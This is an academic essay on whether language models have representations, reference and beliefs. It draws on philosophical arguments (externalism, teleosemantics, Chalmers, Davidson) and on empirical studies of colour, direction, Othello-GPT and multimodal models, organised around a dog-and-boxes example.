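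Researchers can test much of this in a language model. For example, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". Researchers first train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry this information. The researchers then remove it and leave everything else unchanged. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using that information.

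Researchers can also examine the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe of its activations classifies the subject as plural. If changing the activations to represent a singular subject also corrects the verb, this is evidence that misrepresenting the subject caused the error. Millière and Buckner find converging evidence from probes and interventions that language models represent grammatical features. They add that such tests can't establish on their own what a state is supposed to represent, so a theory of function is also needed.

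### Whether training can supply the function

The location of food, unlike grammatical number, is not a feature of text. For things outside language, the information condition is the easier one to meet. People write about boxes because they have dealt with boxes, so their writing carries information about how boxes behave, and a model can pick some of this up. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who knows about enriched uranium only from other people. Few of us have ever been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it.

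Harnad's zebra example reveals a weakness in the comparison. A person who reads about uranium has already learned words such as "metal" and "heavy" through contact, and can build on them. The text-only model has learned no words this way. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case. But the information condition doesn't limit the length of the causal chain, so anyone who excludes the model for this reason has to add a requirement of direct contact and defend it.

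It is harder to see how a text-only model's states could have the right function. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction could provide it. If a careless novelist puts the food in the left box on one page and takes it out of the right box on the next, pretraining rewards the model for predicting "right". A state that persists because it helps the model make such predictions seems to have the function of tracking text, and it can perform that function perfectly even when the text is false.

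Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the immediate function of a language model is to predict tokens, but they argue that post-training can add a function that involves the world. Human raters judge the model's answers partly on truthfulness, which depends on how things are outside the text. So some internal states persist because they help the model produce true answers, which gives them the function of carrying information about the world. When the model gives a false answer, it has failed at something it is supposed to do. These states can have this function without always being accurate, just as prey animals represent predators even though they often mistake harmless things for predators.

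The argument's weak point is that raters can be wrong. Training rewards a false answer as much as a true one if the rater believes it, so one could argue that the model's states have the function of producing answers people accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection always works through imperfect signals, and that raters accept many answers because they are true. Their case is stronger when an automatic checker gives the reward, but a checker that runs computer code does not directly test answers about food and boxes.

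They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone might be enough in a closed domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next legal move. A prompt with several correct examples of a task that depends on facts about the world might also supply a standard by which the model can succeed or fail for the length of the conversation.

On this account, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and matter only if they change what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière give CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, as an example of a model that takes in images but lacks such grounding. They see nothing in its training that would give it the function of representing the world. This contrast with text-only models looks weak. Captions mostly describe what is in their pictures, so CLIP succeeded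 by matching pictures of dogs with words about dogs, and that standard seems at least as closely tied to real dogs as a rater's opinion is.

Their example of a body is more convincing. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a separate controller to carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements could not give the model's states a new function. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot models differ because their developers train perception and action together. Some states in those models persist because they help the robot perform its tasks.

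Even if the whole argument works, it shows only that the model has representations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière agree are not yet beliefs. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them. A commenter on their post made a similar point about feedback controllers, simple devices that keep a machine at a set temperature or speed. Engineers tune the internal states of these devices for success too, which shows how easy the conditions are to meet. To count as a belief, a state would also have to do the other things beliefs do, such as serve as a premise in reasoning and change in response to contrary evidence.

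### Words that inherit their reference

Another argument starts from the model's words rather than its internal states. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might be produced. Ants crawling through sand might happen to leave tracks in that shape, or Luke, who is taking a logic class, might text it to someone after reading it in an unreliable article. The ants' tracks mean nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. The message must therefore be about Peano, even though Luke has never met him, could not tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false.

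Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with the externalist theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, "Peano" refers to Peano because people once used the name for him and others passed it on. Luke joined this chain when he read the article. General words work in much the same way. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech, because the word means what the speaker's community, especially its experts, uses it for. Language models learn from text made up of words with histories like these. If a model counts as a member of the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, however little contact it has had with anything other than text.

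The externalist theory would also settle which side the model's "left" refers to. The model's inferences alone could not, because they would be the same in a mirror-image world. On this theory, "left" refers to the side that the writers of the training text call left, so an identical model's "left" in the mirror-image world would refer to the other side.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the common reasons for doubting that models belong to our linguistic community are weak, though they do not claim to have proved that models do belong. They end with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to use it fluently. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation need not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models because Izzy is human, and we readily assume that he is trying to communicate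 with the people at the other end.

### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they got it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, and your use of the name no longer refers to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Gary Ostertag raises this as a problem for language models, since it is unclear whether they can form such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very undemanding, because small children use names successfully without any clear idea of a linguistic community. Ants still fail to meet this requirement, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet it.

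Two other philosophers in Millière and Buckner's survey think models don't need the intention. Steffen Koch argues that the intention serves to keep new uses of a name consistent with old ones, and that a model's design already ensures this because training makes the model reproduce patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement entirely. She points out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference.

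Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that intentions do more than keep a chain going. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window," though everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so what she said must depend on what she intended. They extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could mean anything under some convention, so speakers need intentions to settle which conventions they are following. They argue that language models have no such intentions and that the models' outputs therefore mean nothing. Readers supply a meaning themselves, as they might with tracks in sand.

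Some of Hattangadi and Schoubye's evidence that models lack intentions does not fit how the models work. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only at the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, each later layer adjusts a token's vector according to the surrounding text, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in passages about caves and cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye also describe fine-tuning as more prediction of likely text, which leaves out training that rewards answers for being true.

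The intentions that Hattangadi and Schoubye require are not very demanding. Someone implicitly intends to say that an animal is in the window if a thought about the animal explains the person's words. A model could meet this condition if it had an internal state that represented the animal and led it to write "bat". Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such states, so their argument depends largely on how the dispute over representation is resolved.

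They have a stronger case against a proposal from an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever. It says that a name in a model's output can refer to the main causal source of the information behind it in the training data. But millions of people are named Muhammad. If the main source were a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. The natural repair is to let the conversation help determine the reference. The left-box example needs the same repair, because training data about other boxes could not make "the left box" refer to this one.

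### Reference without belief, and the problem of new names

A word can refer to something even if whatever produced it has no mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, illustrate this with n-gram models, simple language models that choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in their data. When such a model prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because a causal chain leads from it back through the data to people who used the name for him. Hardly anyone would say that the model believes anything about Shakespeare, just as a photocopier has no beliefs about the people named in the books it copies.

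This is possible because reference and belief depend on different things. On the externalist theory, what a word refers to depends largely on where it came from. Whether the producer of a sentence believes it depends on whether the producer takes it to be true, which shows in what else the producer infers and does. Luke inherited Peano's name and also accepted what the article said, but a photocopier doesn't accept what it copies. Mandelkern and Linzen accordingly distinguish the question of whether a model's words refer from the question of whether the model itself refers. Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory of linguistic functions to argue that a model's words are about the world. Freire and colleagues similarly say that even if this is right, it does not justify attributing mental states to the model.

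Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a text only because it reproduces the text faithfully. A language model composes new text, so Lederman and Mahowald need another reason to think that it preserves meaning. They say that the model's output is sensitive to whether people can understand it. Hattangadi and Schoubye test this by imagining a community whose sentences look identical to English ones but mean very different things. A model trained on this community's text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning at all. They may be right about sensitivity, but an externalist can still say that the two models refer to different things, as in the case of "left" and its mirror image.

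New names are a more serious difficulty. Millière and Buckner report that language models appear to introduce new names, for example for parts of pictures they have made from typed characters. If a model draws a ship this way and names the flag on its mast "Pim", there is no reference to inherit, because nobody has used the word for that flag before. Giving something a new name also seems to require an intention to name it.

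Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict and make sense of its behaviour. On this view, if the best explanation of the label is that the model intended to name the flag, then the model had that intention. Pepp suggests that a more primitive capacity might be enough, that of having a particular object in mind without yet believing or intending anything about it.

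Lederman and Mahowald's response makes the argument from reference less useful for deciding whether language models have beliefs. We can establish that an inherited name refers without assuming that the model has attitudes, and then ask separately whether it believes what it writes. But they explain the reference of a new name by the model's attitudes, so the naming of the flag can't be independent evidence of belief for anyone who doesn't already accept interpretationism.

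### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Many of these worries rest on the idea that nothing can think unless it has, or once had, senses. David Chalmers rejects this idea in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental images. He counts believing as a kind of thinking. The closest historical example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence in mid-air, unable to see, with his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has senses, even though he isn't using them, so Chalmers instead suggests an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

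He argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. He then considers some possible reasons. Sensory experience might be part of every concept, or all thought might depend on relations to the environment or on having a body. He accepts that each claim may hold for some thoughts but finds little reason to extend it to all thoughts. For example, the concept of red may well depend on having seen red, but the concept of two does not seem to require any visual experience.

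A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself, and could wonder whether other thinkers exist. It could not fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means. It arguably could not think about water or Barack Obama either, except as whatever fits some description, because it would have no causal connection to them. A being that could also read and write text, which Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, could think about more, because it could learn about people like Obama from sentences, as we learn about many people from newspapers. This being is the closer parallel to a language model.

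Conceivability is an uncertain guide to what is possible. People who knew no chemistry could have conceived of water without hydrogen, which is impossible. Chalmers recognises that thinking might also have a hidden nature that involves the senses, but replies that nobody has found a convincing candidate. His reply is a judgement about the current evidence, and he admits that his quick arguments are far from conclusive.

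Chalmers's arithmetical system is not human, so it suits an argument about machines better than Kuczynski's brain in a vat does. But we also have less basis for judging that it would think, because it is not human. Chalmers also takes his pure thinkers to be conscious, which makes it easier to accept that they think, but whether language models are conscious is disputed.

Davidson would reject the example. The arithmetical system has never communicated with anyone, so on his view it could not have the idea of being mistaken and could not judge even that one plus one is two. Against externalists, Chalmers relies on the intuition that a being without senses might still think that two plus two is four, which will not persuade someone who lacks that intuition.

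Chalmers's argument shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who concludes that a text-only model can't think because it lacks senses needs to defend the principle that thinking requires senses, and that defence has to cover thought about arithmetic as well as colours. Chalmers does not argue that language models think, and he leaves objections based on consciousness or communicative intent for separate treatment.

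### Who is wrong about the food?

Suppose again that the person kept the food in one hand but typed that it was in the left box. The model answers, "The food is in the left box." The dog would be mistaken in this situation, but philosophers disagree about whether the model has made a mistake.

For Hattangadi and Schoubye, the model has said nothing, so it has said nothing false. A reader who goes to the left box has relied on a meaning they supplied themselves. Bender and Koller would add that the model never had access to what the person meant by the typed account. Searle would say that the model doesn't understand its answer, and that it still wouldn't if it had watched the scene through a camera. Harnad would disagree about the camera, because if it helped the system pick out boxes and food for itself, the system's words could acquire the connection to the world that they now lack.

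If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the sentence can be about this food, and false, as long as the model belongs to our linguistic community. That would not show that the model believed it. Lederman and Mahowald can also count the sentence as false, and their interpretationism would let them attribute a false belief to the model if that made the best sense of its behaviour. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, if post-training gave one of the model's internal states the function of carrying information about where things are, that state now misrepresents where the food is. They would not call the state a belief on that basis alone.

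Chalmers leaves open whether the model thinks. If it does, it could falsely believe that the food is in the left box. Its grasp of "left" would depend on how the word relates to other words and on how other people use it, because it has never perceived one thing to the left of another.

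## Testing what text teaches about the perceived world and what images add

The people who wrote a text-only model's training data had seen colours and moved through space, so their writing partly reflects how colours and directions relate to each other. Researchers can measure how much of this structure the model has learned, and whether a model also trained on images has learned more.

### Measuring structure inside a model

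Most people find orange more like red than like blue. If a model has learned this from text, its internal state for "orange" should be closer to its state for "red" than to its state for "blue". Each state is a long list of numbers, so researchers can calculate the distance between any two. They do this for every pair of colour words, measure how different the colours look to people, and check whether pairs that are close on one measure are also close on the other. This method, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience.

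A match of this kind concerns the whole set of colours at once. To find out what can be learned about a particular colour from the model's states, researchers train a probe to predict how light, red or yellow the colour is from the state for its name, then test the probe on colours left out of its training. Because a flexible probe might memorise the answers, researchers also train it on scrambled data, in which each name goes with the wrong colour, and subtract that score from the real one.

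Both methods can find structure that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner point out that correspondences between one set of things and another are everywhere, so a correspondence matters only if the system's success depends on it. Distances and probes therefore provide evidence only about the information condition for representation. Testing the use condition requires interventions like those on grammatical number.

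### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, started from a chart of 330 colour chips that 51 people had named. For each of the 18 commonest names, they calculated an average position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then took internal states for the same 18 words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models of the time. (These models learned by filling gaps or spotting replaced words, not by continuing a text.)

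Eighteen colours make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues asked, in effect, whether the model and CIELAB agree about which of two pairs is more alike, and summarised the answers as

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of comparisons on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. When BERT read the colour words in sentences from the web, its best layer scored 0.26, which means agreement on roughly 63% of comparisons. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. A probe did better. The share of the variation in colour that it explained was up to 0.78 higher with the real colours than with scrambled ones.

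So text carries information about how colours look, and these models picked some of it up. But Abdou and colleagues also ran the probe on simple counts of which words occur within one to three words of each colour name, and these scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Since nobody would attribute beliefs about colour to a table of word counts, a correspondence of this strength is weak evidence that a model has such beliefs, especially as the study did not intervene on the models to test whether they used the information. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

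Learning from images doesn't guarantee that a network will arrange colours as people do either. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 neural networks with human judgements about 93 colours. Only CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures, matched people in fine detail. In the paper's own tests, several image networks only partly reproduced the boundaries at which people begin to notice a difference between two colours.

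### Directions from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect words it had learned from text to a simple grid world. They showed the model small grids made of 0s and a single 1, each followed by a word for the 1's position, such as "left" or "top". After 20 examples, the model had to supply the word for a new grid. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, was right 45% of the time, and the right word was among its three most likely answers 76% of the time. Guessing among the six possible words would be right about 16% of the time, and the first answers of the smaller GPT-2 models were no better than guessing.

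GPT-3's training data might have included similar grids from the web, and it might have memorised their labels. Patel and Pavlick therefore ran the test again with the labels in the examples swapped, so that "right" meant left and "left" meant right. GPT-3 followed the new labels and scored 44%. When they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations between the words, its score fell to 16%.

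In a harder version, the examples covered only some of the words. A model might be given grids labelled "north" and "east" and then have to name south and west. GPT-3 did so correctly 30% of the time, and 29% when the researchers had rotated all the directions, compared with 8% with random labels. It also named blues after being given the numerical codes for basic colours and a range of reds. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% with random labels. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests that the 34% figure may be too low, since an answer such as "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

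The scores are modest and come from a 2020 model. The comparison between rotated and random labels is more informative, because it fits the earlier argument about a mirror-image world. If text teaches how "left" relates to "right" but not which side is which, a few examples should be enough to orient the whole set of direction words, and rotated examples should work as well as correct ones. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and calls it north, you will infer that west is south.

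However, their grids are text. A 1 is on the left if it comes early in its row, so GPT-3 learned from the examples how to apply "left" to rows of characters. Someone would still have to connect those rows with the two boxes on the floor.

### A board game known only from its moves

Researchers changed the internal states of a small network called Othello-GPT to see what would follow, which neither experiment above did. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on all the moves before it.

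*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the network, which learned only from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. The move it rated most likely was illegal in only about 0.01% of cases. Later researchers found that simple probes could read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, belonged to the player about to move or belonged to the opponent. They then edited the activations to change the represented state of a square, and the network began to predict moves that were legal in the new position.

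Millière and Buckner regard this as perhaps the best evidence that a network trained on sequences can acquire a world model, in the minimal sense of a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and guides the system's behavior. The edits show that the network uses the information the probes found.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network works out the position using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player puts a disc on square A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are already occupied. It shifts the network's states for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and rules in later layers then have to correct it. The researchers also found single units that detect particular arrangements of discs.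 There are 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal, and units in three of the network's eight layers picked out about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early in the game.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also learned one compact procedure, but their best guess was that it has only the collection of rules. This doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board, since the edits still work. One commenter argued that such a network may have no tidier method available. A human player updates the position after each move, but this kind of network can't reuse the finished board from the previous move and must work out the whole position again in a fixed number of layers.

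The finding matters more for how well the network's states fit together. Holding one belief about a board should prevent holding another that conflicts with it, and rules that each cover only a few squares may not ensure this. Millière and Buckner add that no evidence shows the network trying out future moves to find a way to win. Doing so would not have helped it in training, because its games consisted of random legal moves.

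It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to models trained on ordinary text. Every list of moves came from a real game, so keeping track of the board always helped. Ordinary text is often untrue, so keeping track of the world helps less reliably. Millière and Buckner therefore say it is more controversial whether full-sized language models use the structure of the real world in this way.

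### Ratings of thousands of words

Colours and board positions are a narrow sample of what people perceive. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,400 English words, from "flower" to "justice", on 18 scales. They compared the results with earlier ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales did not mention a sense or a part of the body, such as those for whether the word stands for something good or bad, or how easy the thing is to imagine. Six scales measured how much people experience the thing through a sense such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body such as the hand.

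OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Because people differ in their ratings, Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. Each comparison tested one model on one scale. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six of these sensory and action results.

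The models trained on images also improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. The touch scale improved too, perhaps because things that look alike often feel alike.

Xu and colleagues conclude that images probably help, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect because the companies disclose little about how they trained these models. GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues report that the text-only DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. This makes it doubtful that GPT-4 owed its success to images.

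It is also unclear what a low score means. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much human beings do. Because this question is about people in general, someone born without a sense of smell could still answer correctly that people experience flowers by smelling them. A model could also know the answer but score low because it uses the numerical scale differently from people.

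### What later studies found

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, give some support to this last explanation. They tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings were worst for sight, where their correlation with people's was −0.08, or almost no relation. Further training on human ratings of other words raised the similarity between its overall arrangement of English words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58.

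The extra training consisted only of words and numbers, so the model did not need senses to improve. It may have already had much of the information and learned how to express it on the scale, or the ratings may have taught it something new about human experience. But training on similar material in the form of questions and answers hardly helped with the ratings, so the improvement depended on the task.

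*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images. When people list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word such as "justice", they often mention feelings and other inner states. The models mentioned these less and relied more on associated words. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.37, although two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When the researchers instead asked for ratings on given dimensions, such as emotion or touch, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people.

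The models therefore had information that they used the way people do only when the question pointed to it. This bears on whether they have beliefs, because we expect people to use their beliefs without being prompted, as Sydney does when she walks to the fridge for a beer without anyone asking her where it is.

A text-only model can also hold visual information that shows up only with some prompts. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions to text-only models in the Qwen3 family, let them continue writing, and compared their internal states with those of a network trained only on pictures. When a model was prompted to imagine seeing the scene, the captions it treated as similar more often had pictures that the image network also treated as similar. Prompting it to imagine hearing the scene brought its pattern of similarities closer to that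 of a network trained on sounds.

The effect depended on appropriate detail. It shrank when the researchers removed the sensory words from the model's text, and adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse. The practical benefit was small. When one model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions, telling it to imagine seeing raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

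To isolate what images contribute, researchers need pairs of models that differ in little else. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, using text-only questions that require knowing which categories things belong to, such as that a dog is a kind of animal. The models with image training often did better, but the researchers found no significant difference in the knowledge itself, only in how the models applied it.

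Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, report a larger effect. Meta's Llama models with vision outscored their text-only counterparts on typed questions, by 77.5% to 68.0% for the smaller pair, and the gap was widest for questions about concrete things. Learning from images may not be the cause, because developers can add vision to a language model without changing the weights it uses for text. If Meta did that here, learning from images could not have changed how the model answers typed questions, and some other difference in training would have to explain the gain.

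*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) avoids this problem with a much smaller model. Before training the model on text alone, the researcher set its starting vector for each picturable word to an average of image features from regions that showed the thing. Traces of these visual features remained at the end of training, and the model did consistently better on a test of which properties objects have. So images can teach a language model something that the same amount of text does not, at least when that amount is as small as ten million words. Large models learn from far more text, which may teach them much of the same thing. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading.

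### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colours also learn about them largely from language. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours, and answer questions about them, much as sighted people do. Suppose someone tells a woman blind from birth that the left box is red and the right one is blue. She can infer that the left box is closer in colour to an orange than the right one is, and she will be wrong if that person mixed up the boxes. We readily say that she believes the left box is red.

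Her case shows that a person can have beliefs about a colour without having seen it. At most, as Chalmers would allow, she lacks part of what a sighted person means by "red". It would therefore be inconsistent to deny that a language model has beliefs about red merely because it has never seen anything red.

But the woman has other senses. She learned what a box is partly with her hands, and she can touch this one while someone tells her its colour. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and internal bodily sensations can also supply knowledge related to vision. Her colour words, like Harnad's "zebra", build on words she learned through contact with things, and the text-only model has no such contact. The comparison with blindness therefore answers an objection based on one missing sense, but not one based on the lack of all senses.

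### How an image enters a language model

Suppose a user gives a multimodal model a photograph of the two open boxes and asks where the food is. In a common design, an image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, divides the photograph into small squares. For example, it would divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder turns each square into a vector and adjusts that vector according to what the other squares contain.

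The encoder's vectors don't match the ones the language model uses for text, so another component converts them. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with those for the words of the question. Its layers can combine the vector for "food" with the vectors for the part of the photograph that shows the food, just as they combine the vectors of related words. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, as usual.

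The conversion can be very simple. Merullo and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, left an image encoder and a text-only language model unchanged and trained only a linear projection between them, which multiplies each image vector by one table of numbers. The language model performed competitively with this input. A linear projection can rotate and stretch an arrangement of vectors but can't build a new one, so the two networks must already have arranged things in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that this similarity is greater for larger language models.

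Some multimodal models instead use an adapter, extra layers through which the language model draws on the image, and Google trained Gemini on text together with images, charts and video. Joint training matters for views on which a word's meaning depends on how the speaker learned it. The language model in Merullo and colleagues' system had learned "dog" entirely from text before it received its first picture, whereas pictures of dogs can help shape how a jointly trained model uses the word.

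### What a photograph adds to a description

The camera recorded light from the boxes, and that recording determined the numbers the encoder received. If the food had been in the right box, those numbers would have been different, whatever anyone believed or chose to write. A typed account doesn't depend on the boxes this directly. It changes with the food's location only if the person typing knows where the food is and reports it honestly.

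A multimodal model can therefore use the photograph to correct what it has read. If the person holding the food in one hand types that it is in the left box, a text-only model can check this only against other text. A multimodal model that receives a photograph of the open, empty left box can reply that the food isn't there. The photograph also helps to determine which boxes the conversation is about.

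A photograph can correct the model only about what it shows. A dog can walk around the box and sniff it, but the model receives only what somebody chose to photograph, and the food may have moved since. Video narrows this gap in time, but a model that can't move the camera or ask for another picture still can't look where it needs to.

Whether a multimodal model has senses depends on what we require of a sense. Chalmers distinguishes three things that usually go together in perception: input from the outside world, a particular kind of experience, and a picture-like form of representation. A multimodal model clearly has the input. Its image vectors may count as picture-like, since they start from the layout of the photograph, but whether it has any experience is as disputed as it is for text-only models. Chalmers uses a broad definition that requires only one of the three, so a multimodal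 model has senses by that definition. He also mentions that text input might count as a kind of sense, in which case text-only models would have a sense too.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can receive an image and still answer from what it learned elsewhere. Early tests that asked questions about pictures made this easy. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues found that in one widely used collection, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a" was "yes" 87% of the time, because people had mostly asked about things that were there. To correct this, they paired each question with two similar pictures that had different answers.

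Much stronger models can make a similar mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models were right only about 17% of the time on average and tended to give the usual number. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, so the models had failed to use information that was in the original pictures. The exact figures may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced these.

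The models that made these errors still used the pictures, because they had to process a picture to recognise its logo. They then took the number of stripes from earlier training. People also see what they expect, and many would miss the fourth stripe at a glance. But a person who has reason to doubt the first answer can count again, and the second count depends on the stripes in the picture.

A researcher can test the boxes example the same way, by keeping the question fixed and varying whether the photograph shows the food in the left box, the right box or neither. Another photograph can contradict the typed account. If the answer follows the photograph throughout, the model is using the image to locate the food. If the model keeps answering "left" because the account mentioned the left box, the image makes no difference to that answer. A model could score well on ordinary photographs in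 either case, because captions and common knowledge usually agree with what a photograph shows.

### Which grounding conditions images meet

Images help most to satisfy the information condition. Text already carries some information about the world, but an image provides a more direct connection, tied to a particular scene. It also supplies part of the sensory connection that Harnad called for.

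The use condition needs checking feature by feature. The same model might use a photograph to tell which box the food is in but rely on learned associations to say how many stripes are on the wrapper. Interventions can settle such cases, but knowing that a model accepts images is not enough.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an image input doesn't by itself give the model's states the function of representing the world. Training that rewards correct answers about photographs is a better candidate for giving them that function, because what the camera recorded determines whether the answers are right. A rater can also check these answers against the photograph, which is easier than checking claims about distant events.

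Models trained on images as well as text meet Davidson's requirements only partly. If a user and a model discuss the same photograph, each can respond to it and to what the other writes about it, which comes closer to his triangle than an exchange about boxes that only the user can see. Such a model also has some history with dogs, though only through photographs that other people took. It is unclear whether he would have accepted photographs in place of the dogs.

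Adding images does not affect Searle's objection or Bender and Koller's. An image also does not determine whether the model takes anything to be true. The same pixels could come from a photograph of the room, a film still or an advertisement for boxes, and only the photograph of the room would justify concluding that there is food in the left box.

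## Applying the criteria based on action

Philosophers who favour an action criterion would judge whether a model believes anything by what it does. On their view, believing that the food is in the left box is largely a matter of being ready to go there when you want food.

### Beliefs as guides

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early version of this view in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey worked out what such a creature believes by asking what would have to be true for its behaviour to be useful. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so that is what the chicken believes. Ramsey then turned to beliefs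 that people express in words, which he thought a better subject for logic.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a passage from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) that defines belief and desire together. Roughly, you believe that P if you are disposed to do what would tend to satisfy your desires in a world where P and your other beliefs were true. You desire that P if you are disposed to do what would tend to bring P about in a world where your beliefs were true.

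The dog in the left-box example meets this definition easily. It wants food, and walking to the left box would get it food if the food were there. If the person kept the food in one hand, the dog still has a belief, though a false one, because the walk would have succeeded if the food had been in the box. A single walk is not enough, because a disposition covers many possible situations. We also expect the dog to go round a chair in its way, to head for the other side if someone swaps the boxes in front of it, and to stay put if it has just eaten.

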